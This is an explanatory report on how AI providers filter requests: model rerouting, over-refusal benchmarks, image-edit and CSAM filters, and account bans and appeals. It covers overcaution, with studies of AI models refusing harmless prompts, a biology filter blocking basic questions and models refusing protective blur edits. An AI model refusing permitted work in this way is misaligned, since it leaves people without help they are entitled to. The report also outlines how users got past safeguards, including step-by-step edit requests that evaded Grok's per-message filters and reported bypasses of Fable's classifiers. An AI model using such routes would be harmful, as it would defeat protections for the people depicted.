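Instead of refusing a flagged request, a provider can reroute it to another model, usually a more cautious or less capable one. Rerouting was central to Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable was the company's most capable generally available model, and Anthropic feared that people could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and Anthropic notified the user. A small group of approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable with some of these safeguards lifted.

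At first the biology filter caught nearly everything to do with biology. Silicon Canals reported that Fable could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic defended them by saying that it would otherwise have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing the model with the filter probably suited most people, who got Fable for everything else and a capable substitute for biology, but it served biologists poorly.

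The filters have since become stricter on cybersecurity and less restrictive on biology. Anthropic suspended Fable on June 12 after the US government imposed export controls, which followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic rewrote and retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and drug design still trigger a switch. The August update shows that a provider can reduce false positives by improving the classifier, not only by moving the threshold, and still catch most harmful requests.

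Under the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. Requests about sensitive biology, or about a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI models, go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, but the same request may cause another switch if it is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or choose a weaker model. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked, with no substitute answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar but much narrower system for Opus 5 and 5.5.

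Anthropic was less open about one restriction at launch. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, users were told when the hacking and biology filters fired, while a safeguard against advanced AI development appeared further down in the long technical document released with the model. Silicon Canals called this restriction silent. Anthropic now includes it among the visible switches, which is a clear improvement because someone who gets a worse answer without knowing why may blame their own prompt or rely on the answer as the best the model can do.

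ChatGPT first switched models in emotional conversations. OpenAI (2025) said that it was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, or to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI considered these models better at handling distress, and they were not necessarily weaker than the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that switching happens message by message and is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model "when asked".

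Many paying users were furious, as TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported. They had chosen a particular model, often GPT-4o for its warmer tone, but got another one whenever the subject became sensitive. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user describes answers labelled "GPT-5 used", which suggests that at least some switches were visible afterwards. But a small label is easier to miss than Anthropic's notice. OpenAI had a good reason to switch models for someone in crisis, and a large banner might feel cold at such a moment. Still, a clear label on every switched answer would have taken little effort and avoided much of the suspicion.

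The dispute is now partly out of date. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT use in February 2026 and made GPT-6 the standard chat model in October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. It is unclear how much of the 2025 routing remains in the new system.

OpenAI has also rerouted requests that it suspected were for hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers moved high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first only one version of the tool showed notices, with the others to follow, so some users could be switched to the weaker model without being told. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who use the API can get error messages and temporarily lose access if suspicious traffic exceeds a set level. These restrictions can affect a whole organisation if it doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier.

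### How often the filters get it wrong

Researchers test for wrongful refusals with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. *Discern Truth from Falsehood (2026)* gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Two common collections of such prompts are XSTest and OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and had another AI model label each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The score is the share of replies labeled as either kind of refusal.

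Leading models now do well on the older tests of this type. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models (2026)* sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models, each in a fresh conversation, and counted a refusal only if two AI judges from different companies agreed. The models refused so few of the harmless prompts in the classic collections that these tests barely distinguished one model from another. This is progress, but it is weak evidence about the complete products, because the study recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately and its conversations had no uploaded files or worrying history to confuse a filter.

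Independent testers had more trouble with Fable, which relies heavily on the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model in June 2026 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The tests were meant to measure ability, so at least some of these blocks were probably the kind of false positives that ordinary expert users would also encounter.

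Most figures on missed harm come from the providers. In the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, Yuan and colleagues also gave human reviewers 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated about 10% of GPT-5's answers unsafe, against 15% of o3's. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less severe, with 14.7% carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

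OpenAI's October 2025 tests on suicide and self-harm used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of them, up from 77% for the version released that August. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. The desired response is also not always obvious, since clinicians who rated answers in the same project agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

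In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. As of October, however, ChatGPT's chat tab used GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for those on the Free and Go plans, so most users weren't talking to Astra.

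At Fable's launch, Anthropic said that an outside partner had found no case in which the model complied with a harmful hacking request made in a single message. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a general bypass after only brief testing. Both results can be true because a filter can block every simple request and still fail against a specialist who keeps trying.

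The providers' figures on false positives are much less informative. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. The filter in the base-rate example flags 1.1% of conversations, yet about 91% of those flags are wrong. The 85% cut in biology switches also counts all switches, although most of those eliminated were probably false positives. OpenAI says only that it expects its hacking safeguards to affect a "very small portion" of traffic. To judge a filter, an outsider would need to know what share of harmless requests it blocks and what share of its blocks are mistakes.

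Anthropic has disclosed that, as of September 2026, Fable's classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates for biology, distillation and advanced AI development. The company is confident enough in these three to charge for requests they block before Claude has written anything, and it says that charging helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for blocks in other categories at that stage. A biology student whose harmless question is blocked can therefore pay for the blocked request and again for the answer from Opus.

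## How image requests and uploads are filtered

An image tool can check the written prompt, any uploaded picture, and the finished image before showing it. Each check can catch things the others miss. A harmless-sounding prompt may still produce a gory picture, and a request like "make the dress shorter" can be harmful when the uploaded photograph shows a classmate.

### What each check catches

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, shows how much the checks on the prompt and the finished image contribute to filtering. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and let the model generate them. A grading model then used the consensus of ten judgements to identify the images that broke OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI worked out which checks would have caught them. The test covered the model's instant mode and its thinking mode, which reasons and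 can search the web before generating an image.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that the finished-image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed violations, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

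The check on the finished image catches more violations than the prompt check, probably because it can assess what the model drew. But in instant mode the prompt check still caught 60 violations that the image check missed. In thinking mode the model drew far fewer bad pictures, because OpenAI had trained it to turn hostile requests into safe pictures. Both checks did worse in that mode, probably because the remaining violations were harder to spot, so bad pictures would have reached the user at about the same rate.

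OpenAI reports results by subject for Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, which was released in September. Unsafe images got past every check for 1.09% of the hostile prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare. The figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, but the difference is not statistically significant. With Sunburst, the system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 9.2% of the political ones. Another 90.4% of the political prompts produced a picture that counted as safe, so someone who asks for a forbidden political image is more likely to get a tamer picture than a refusal. Requests related to wrongdoing had the highest failure rates, at 2.86% with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare.

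Failures in everyday use should be much rarer, since few people write prompts like these. Neither system card reports how often the checks block harmless requests, so a novelist who wants an illustration of a siege can't tell from them how likely she is to get one.

An image can also contain text, including information that a text filter would block. Before the April release, OpenAI tried to get the model to draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a few of them accurate enough to be of some use. OpenAI now applies an image version of its biological safety policy to all of the image tool's inputs and outputs.

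### Why photographs of real people are harder

A user who wants a picture of a real person from a written prompt normally has to name someone whose face the model has learned. This mostly limits such pictures to famous people, and the provider can check prompts for names. An uploaded photograph removes this limit because it can supply the face of someone the model has never encountered, such as a neighbour or a former partner. When OpenAI built image generation into ChatGPT, it listed the ability to transform one image into another among the new risks (OpenAI, 2025).

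OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids editing a picture of any real person without their explicit consent. No filter can apply this rule directly, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented to the edit, and a checkbox would only record the user's claim. For example, a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it and a stranger who has copied her holiday photo can upload the same file with the same instruction.

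Providers can avoid this problem by blocking some edits for everyone, as SpaceXSI's rule against sexualising real people nominally does. The woman with the swimsuit then loses a legitimate use, which seems reasonable given what the stranger could do. Providers can also collect consent in advance. OpenAI's video app Sora let people record a "cameo" of themselves and allow others to use their likeness. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested Sora in 2025, the app made no videos of people without a tagged cameo, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). However, the detection company Reality Defender used more sophisticated methods to get deepfakes out of Sora within a day of its release.

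Requests for abusive edits often avoid the obvious words. In January 2026, X announced a block on revealing edits of real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). This followed a flood of such pictures, including at least 1.8 million of women, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) analysed about 50,000 public conversations on X from February 19 to March 27, 2026, in which Grok had made an image. Even so soon after the block, it estimates that 2.94% to 3.05% of these conversations produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent.

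Many of these requests were for small changes. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of the abusive conversations, a different pose or angle in 20.2%, and a change of material or transparency in 14.7%. Only 42.2% involved removing clothes or adding nudity. A filter that checks each instruction separately can allow every step towards a picture it would have blocked as a single request, so the researchers want safeguards that assess the whole conversation. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, so protecting a list of celebrities would leave many people unprotected.

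The study included only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it can't show how often Grok refused. Such pictures also seem hard to classify. The AI model the researchers used flagged 2,643 conversations, but only about 1,500 remained after human annotation.

### Filters that mostly read the instruction

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested whether image editors take the uploaded picture into account at all. They took 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures in 11 categories, including violence, hate and sexual content, and paired each with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three were protective (such as blurring private details) and three were harmful (such as making unsafe content more prominent). They sent the resulting 5,940 combinations to image models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

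Google's model refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%, respectively. When the instruction was harmful, refusal rates for safe and unsafe pictures differed by less than half a percentage point. OpenAI's model refused one of the harmful instructions every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although OpenAI's own moderation service gave both the same score. The researchers suspect that the model was reacting to particular words.

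A tool may not need to refuse to brighten a violent photograph, because the violence is already there and a news editor may have good reason to ask. Improving the quality of a sexual image made without consent is different, since it could help the image spread. Yang and colleagues count refusals of such neutral edits as a strength but acknowledge that this is debatable. Both models also refused about a fifth of requests to blur or tone down an unsafe picture. Those refusals are harder to defend, because a cautious provider should want people to make these protective edits.

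Sexual content was the main exception to the pattern. OpenAI's model allowed 14.8% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures, compared with 60.4% for safe pictures in the same category. For hate, it allowed slightly more edits to the unsafe pictures than to the safe ones. Developers have worked on nudity detectors for over a decade, and nudity is also easier to recognise than a hateful flag or gesture, whose meaning depends much more on context.

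The researchers used the API to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, which are older or smaller than the models in the current apps. ChatGPT's combined check of photograph and instructions appears in the September system card but not in the April one, so the gap may be smaller in ChatGPT today. Refusals also depend heavily on the provider. The researchers ran an openly available version of Alibaba's model on their own computers, and it refused nothing.

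### Known and new child abuse images

Providers handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM) differently from other forbidden content because possessing or creating it is a crime in the United States. The basic tool is hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the hashes of known illegal images, so the provider doesn't need to keep the images. With a simple hash, changing a single pixel changes the whole fingerprint, so services can use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

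A match is strong evidence, but the method can only find images that someone has already identified. It misses new photographs and is little help against newly generated pictures. To catch these, providers use classifiers trained to recognise the visual features of such material. Classifiers make more mistakes because they estimate whether a new image fits the category. For example, one might flag a photograph of a rash on a child's body that a parent sent with a question about treatment.

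OpenAI scans every image and video that users upload to its consumer services for child sexual abuse material, according to its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024. It uses tools from Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds child protection technology. One tool compares the file with hashes of known material, and another is a classifier for possible new material. If the classifier flags the file, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a human moderator reviews it. If the moderator decides that the file is illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police. If the moderator decides that the file is not illegal, OpenAI checks it against its ordinary usage policies.

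Human review matters because a mistake could lead to a police report about an innocent parent. The temporary removal limits the harm while the moderator decides.

Checking uploads also stops abuse that produces no new image. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail, or who include it in a sexual role-play. OpenAI says it reports uploads of CSAM and requests for it, and bans the accounts.

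### What the NCMEC figures measure

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is 69% more than the 75,027 reports it sent in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 15,079 for the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or other dangers to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

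The totals depend on how many people use a product, what they can do with it and how hard the provider looks, so they don't show that Claude is eight times safer than ChatGPT. A company that scanned nothing could report almost nothing. OpenAI's total may also include many requests that its model refused, which are successes for the filter.

OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that the company may report the same user or file several times, and that follow-up reports on serious cases count towards the total, so the number of reports does not equal the number of offenders or images. The rise in reports since 2025 could reflect more users, better detection, more abuse or all three. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) says that its figures show the scale of Thorn's work but "do not capture everything".

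A better measure would be the share of illegal material that gets past the filters, but the law makes this hard to test. OpenAI says that US law forbids it to test its models with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if simulated, and it has supported a New York bill to protect responsible detection and reporting work. Outside researchers face the same obstacle, so the public has far more evidence about how well these products block gore than about how well they block CSAM.

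### Nudity, children and artists' styles

Midjourney bans nudity, and under Google's guidelines, Gemini should avoid erotic content. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's filters blocked most of the sexual prompts. Grok Imagine, SpaceXSI's image tool, is more permissive about invented people. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that with adult settings on, Grok could show limited nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, and that the rules might vary by country, according to The Tatva.

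The January block on revealing images of real people didn't work everywhere at first. On the day of the announcement, reporters with a free account could still get such images from the Grok app, according to a test TechYes published. A block on the Grok account that answers posts on X does not necessarily cover the separate app.

Bans on sexual images of children are much less disputed. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both forbid such images and report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. An invented person has no actual age, however, so a filter has to judge age by appearance. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 Grok images and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini estimated the ages, and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. A strict filter will inevitably block some pictures of young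 adults because they look younger than they are.

Rules on artists' styles are easier to automate when they depend on names. The Verge, citing OpenAI's documentation, reported that in 2025 ChatGPT refused requests for the style of a living artist. But it allowed the styles of studios, and users made huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is still alive. The Decoder found that ChatGPT sometimes blocked Ghibli requests too, citing copyright, apparently against OpenAI's intentions. A rule that depends on names gives limited protection to a painter's style, since a user can describe the style without naming anyone. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention artists. SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy bans copyright infringement but has no separate rule on style.

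### Public figures and false pictures

OpenAI's 2025 image policy lets ChatGPT draw many public figures from a written prompt. This makes satire easier, but public figures who object have to opt out themselves by filling in a form. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, defended the looser approach by arguing that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create.

In the Tow Center's October 2025 test, researchers asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all of them and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including J. D. Vance and Kamala Harris. Gemini had been among the strictest, but after an update that month it made realistic images of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and others, CJR reported. A politician at a protest isn't a harmful subject in itself, so these results mainly measure how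 permissive each product was.

In February 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked image generators for pictures of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians. Grok Imagine made convincing fakes of all five, including one of a younger Trump and Epstein surrounded by young girls, according to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', study says* (2026). Gemini declined to show Epstein with Trump.

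Gemini did worse when the falsehood was less obvious. NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro image model with 30 false claims, five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, global brands and Russian influence operations. The model made a convincing image for every claim, including a fake Russian passport for Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky and a graph supposedly showing that measles protects against cancer. Nothing in such a graph looks dangerous, so a filter would have to detect that the claim is false in order to block it.

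These tests are small and use prompts chosen to cause trouble, and providers can change their filters within weeks. They are good evidence that a particular failure is possible, but not of how often it happens. Evidence from real use is biased towards abuse that happens in public. *Grok’d*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, observes that ChatGPT and Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok, and takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards work. They probably do help, but Grok posts its pictures publicly on X, while most ChatGPT pictures stay in private conversations where researchers can't count them.

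Providers also mark images so that people can later identify them as AI-generated. ChatGPT Images 2.5 adds C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The watermark is harder to lose than the metadata, which a screenshot can remove. These marks can help a journalist expose a fake passport, but they do much less for a woman depicted in a fake nude, because people may share the image even when they know it isn't real.

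## Warnings, bans and appeals

When a filter blocks a prompt or picture, the user loses one answer. If the provider decides that the request broke its rules, it can also take action against the user, up to closing the account permanently. An appeal is the user's main chance to show whether they broke the rules or wrote something innocent that a classifier misread, such as a siege scene.

### From a warning to permanent closure

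According to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, an automated system recorded each account's violations and sent warnings that the company might terminate the account. Someone who kept misusing one service could lose access to that service or the whole account. Egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, could lead straight to termination. OpenAI said that violations that could lead to termination typically came from manual review by trained staff. Using software to track violations and people to judge them is sensible, though "typically" allows for exceptions, and the report has no figure for them.

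OpenAI's penalties now have more steps. As of November 2026, its help article *OpenAI account warnings, safety suspensions, and closures* lists three. A warning tells users that something they did may conflict with the rules, but doesn't restrict the account by itself. A safety suspension limits access temporarily, and a closure is permanent. Some warnings come with a deadline, and OpenAI may close the account if the user hasn't dealt with the problem by then. The article doesn't mention the automated record of violations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts violations in the same way.

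The temporary suspension is the main addition. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account temporarily (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). A pause suits this kind of evidence better than a ban because a long-running pattern can be innocent, as the novelist's work on her siege is.

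OpenAI has also added steps before a ban for some child-safety violations. In 2025 it said it banned accounts for uploading or requesting child sexual abuse material. By November 2026, ChatGPT could respond to a request for such material with a warning, then a possible suspension, and permanent removal for repeated violations, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. One possible reason is that a written request is much easier to misinterpret than an uploaded file that matches a known illegal image.

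For other violations, OpenAI still skips the warnings. When it decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to cut off access immediately and tries to stop the person from opening new accounts. The company also locks accounts for reasons other than misconduct. It may restrict an account that someone else seems to have broken into, or disable one whose owner missed a deadline for verifying their identity or age. Owners resolve these cases by securing the account or completing the check, and there is a separate process for correcting a wrong age estimate.

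Anthropic can warn users, and it can suspend or terminate their accounts. As an intermediate step, it sometimes applies stricter filters to repeat offenders. Its help article on appeals lists three reasons for bans, which are repeated violations of the Usage Policy, breaches of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, so a developer can get one because of what its users typed. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while its members' own accounts remain in good standing.

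OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service in the data it files under EU law. One piece of content can also lead to several recorded actions. The suspension figures are therefore higher than the number of users who were locked out.

### How to appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic organise appeals differently. OpenAI mostly starts from the email that announced the penalty, while Anthropic starts from the banned account itself.

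| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against a ban | Link in the closure email, or a web form if the user can't open that email | Form on claude.ai, after logging in with the banned account |
| Appeal against a temporary suspension | Link in the suspension email | The same form |
| Appeal against a warning | Link in the warning email, or a web form | By email |
| What to supply | User ID and organisation ID if available; relevant activity; why the decision was a mistake | For a warning, details of the situation and the account; for a ban, what the form asks for |
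| Who reviews | A "human agent", according to the 2024 report | The Safeguards team |
| Deadline for appealing | None stated | None stated |
| Reasons for the penalty | OpenAI "may" give them | Not promised in the appeal instructions |
| Second appeal | None after a final decision, according to staff | Not mentioned in the instructions |

If OpenAI closes the novelist's account over her siege scenes, she first looks for the closure email, which should contain the reason and the appeal link. If she has received separate emails about a suspension and a closure, each link is for appealing that decision only. If no email arrived, she has to contact Support through the Help Center. She then explains what she was writing and why the closure was a mistake. If she suspects that someone else used the account, she adds the dates and how she has secured it. For charges she doesn't recognise, OpenAI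 also asks for the date and amount of each and some card details, but never the full card number.

This is clearer than OpenAI's earlier instructions. In May 2026, OpenAI told users they could object to any enforcement action by emailing one address or contacting Support. In June, *Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?* explained the link and the form, but only for deactivated accounts. Users can now see how to contest a warning before it contributes to a more serious penalty.

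The instructions don't mention that a user may get only one proper chance to appeal. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a staff member told a banned user that Support can't reverse a final decision or start a second review. Another user, in *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, quotes a rejection email: "We will no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case." This user had written only a brief appeal, not realising that it would probably be the last. According to the same post, Support then kept recommending the appeal link, even though the rejection had ruled out further appeals. OpenAI could easily add a sentence to the appeal form telling people to include everything the first time.

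Someone banned from Claude can still log in, which avoids the problem of a missing email and usually lets them export their data. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member can press a button to request a review. Anthropic gives no target time for decisions and warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email. Its decisions may also be final in practice. Anthropic used the word "final" in October when it rejected appeals from users in Russia and Hong Kong who had connected through a VPN, according to the Russian site Kod.ru, as cited in VPNLab's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026). A VPN (virtual private network) can hide which country a user is in.

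These routes apply only to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Users of Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Midjourney or Character.AI need to follow the instructions in the notice they receive or on the provider's help pages. Microsoft's and SpaceXSI's terms give the companies very broad rights to cut people off, but a right to ban someone without notice doesn't rule out an appeal afterwards.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a formal appeal against a single refusal. OpenAI's *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked?* comes closest. It tells users who think a prompt was wrongly blocked that they can contact Support, but doesn't promise a decision. This hardly matters for most refusals, since rewording the request is quicker than writing to anyone. It matters more if the refused request counts against the account. One user with a single blocked search says that they looked up a film connected with a widely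 reported criminal case, that ChatGPT refused, and that OpenAI closed their account the next day for "Child Sexualization Activity". If this is accurate, the user had no opportunity to explain the search until after the ban.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes its totals for bans, appeals and overturns every six months. The table combines the totals for the second half of 2024 from Anthropic (2025) with those from Anthropic's August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates. The percentages are calculated from these rounded totals.

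| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals | Overturns as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

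About 3% to 4% of appeals succeeded over three half-year periods, but almost 11% did in the first half of 2026. Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold from the previous six months, while the number of bans overturned grew about 25-fold.

The last column shows that Anthropic reversed about one ban in 270. This would be its error rate only if everyone it wrongly banned had appealed and the reviewers had decided every appeal correctly. There was only one appeal for every 29 bans, and some innocent users surely gave up, never saw the notice or opened an account with a competitor.

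The share of successful appeals isn't an error rate either, because people who appeal aren't typical of everyone Anthropic bans. A novelist who has lost her drafts has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who opened fifty accounts to send spam can just open another. Mistakes are therefore probably more common among appealed bans than among bans in general. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans had been wrong, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. If the successful appeals were the only mistakes, the number would be 42,000. The true number is probably between the two, but the higher figure is nearly 30 times the lower.

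Dividing one half-year's overturns by the same half-year's bans can also be quite misleading when the number of bans is rising this fast. Anthropic may grant an appeal in January against a ban from December, so some of the 42,000 overturns probably concern bans from 2025, when there were far fewer. It will also have decided some appeals against the newest bans only after June.

The totals also mix different kinds of ban. In February and August 2025, Anthropic described enforcing only its Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also listed its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions. Banning an account because someone created it in an unsupported country doesn't require judging what they wrote. The totals therefore can't show how often Anthropic mistakes fiction for a threat.

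The wider description doesn't explain the jump in successful appeals, because Anthropic already used it for the second half of 2025, when only 3.3% of appeals succeeded. The jump could have come from more mistaken bans, more generous reviewers, or one large batch of errors that Anthropic later reversed. Anthropic offers no explanation alongside the numbers. It could estimate its error rate by having different reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones.

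Even so, Anthropic's totals are more useful than OpenAI's main transparency page, which covers government requests for data and child-safety reports but gives no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes its EU complaint data in separate files. It says it bans ChatGPT users only in "a very limited set of circumstances", but nobody can check this without a total. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. But as Rijo points out, it has not committed to including the number of banned accounts or of chats that ChatGPT ended automatically.

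### Comparison with social platforms

Users of large social platforms win their complaints much more often. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses the reports that very large platforms filed under the DSA for the second half of 2025. Where the platforms disclosed outcomes, they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%. TikTok reversed 46.2%. Automattic approved 42% of users' appeals on its blogging site Tumblr in the same period, and another 10% were duplicates.

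Anthropic's 10.6% is well below those rates but close to YouTube's 9.6% and Snapchat's 11.8%. Rates vary so widely that the overall average is a poor standard for judging any one platform. The average also includes online shops such as SHEIN, a clothing retailer that reversed 93.5% of the decisions users disputed. That figure probably has more to do with product listings than with anything like a chatbot ban.

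The reversal rate depends on who complains and how willing the company is to reverse its decisions, as well as on how many mistakes it made. A low rate can mean that the first decisions were good or that the reviewers rarely question them. Maynard therefore gives the rate too much credit in calling it the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate".

Chatbot bans also differ from many complaints to social platforms, which concern a single post, video or listing. A reviewer can look at that item again, and restoring it usually carries little risk. A chatbot ban may be based on months of conversations, and reversing it gives the person back a tool that the provider thinks they misused. Some extra caution is reasonable when the suspected misuse is serious, but it will also keep more innocent people banned.

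Independent review gives a better idea of how reliable a company's own reviewers are. In the EU, users can take some disputes with platforms to an outside body. Such bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and 85.5% went against the platform, according to Maynard. That figure overstates the number of proven mistakes if many platforms failed to supply the evidence. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 7,000 default decisions because it couldn't review the content. It sided with the user in 59% of the roughly 3,000 cases it could review. That isn't a general error rate, because it only covers disputes people cared enough about to pursue, but it does suggest that the companies' own reviews miss many mistakes.

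Account suspensions are the hardest cases for an outsider to review. Appeals Centre Europe reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of them, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content needed for an independent review. A chatbot ban would raise the same problem, probably in a worse form, because the evidence may be a long private conversation rather than a public post.

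Companies also have a problem with junk complaints. In the same half-year, large platforms imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, more than 1.5 million of them on YouTube. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process, for example by submitting manifestly unfounded notices. These penalties shouldn't deter someone with one honest appeal, but the volume of junk complaints explains why a provider might want software to sort appeals before a person reads them.

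### Does a person read the appeal?

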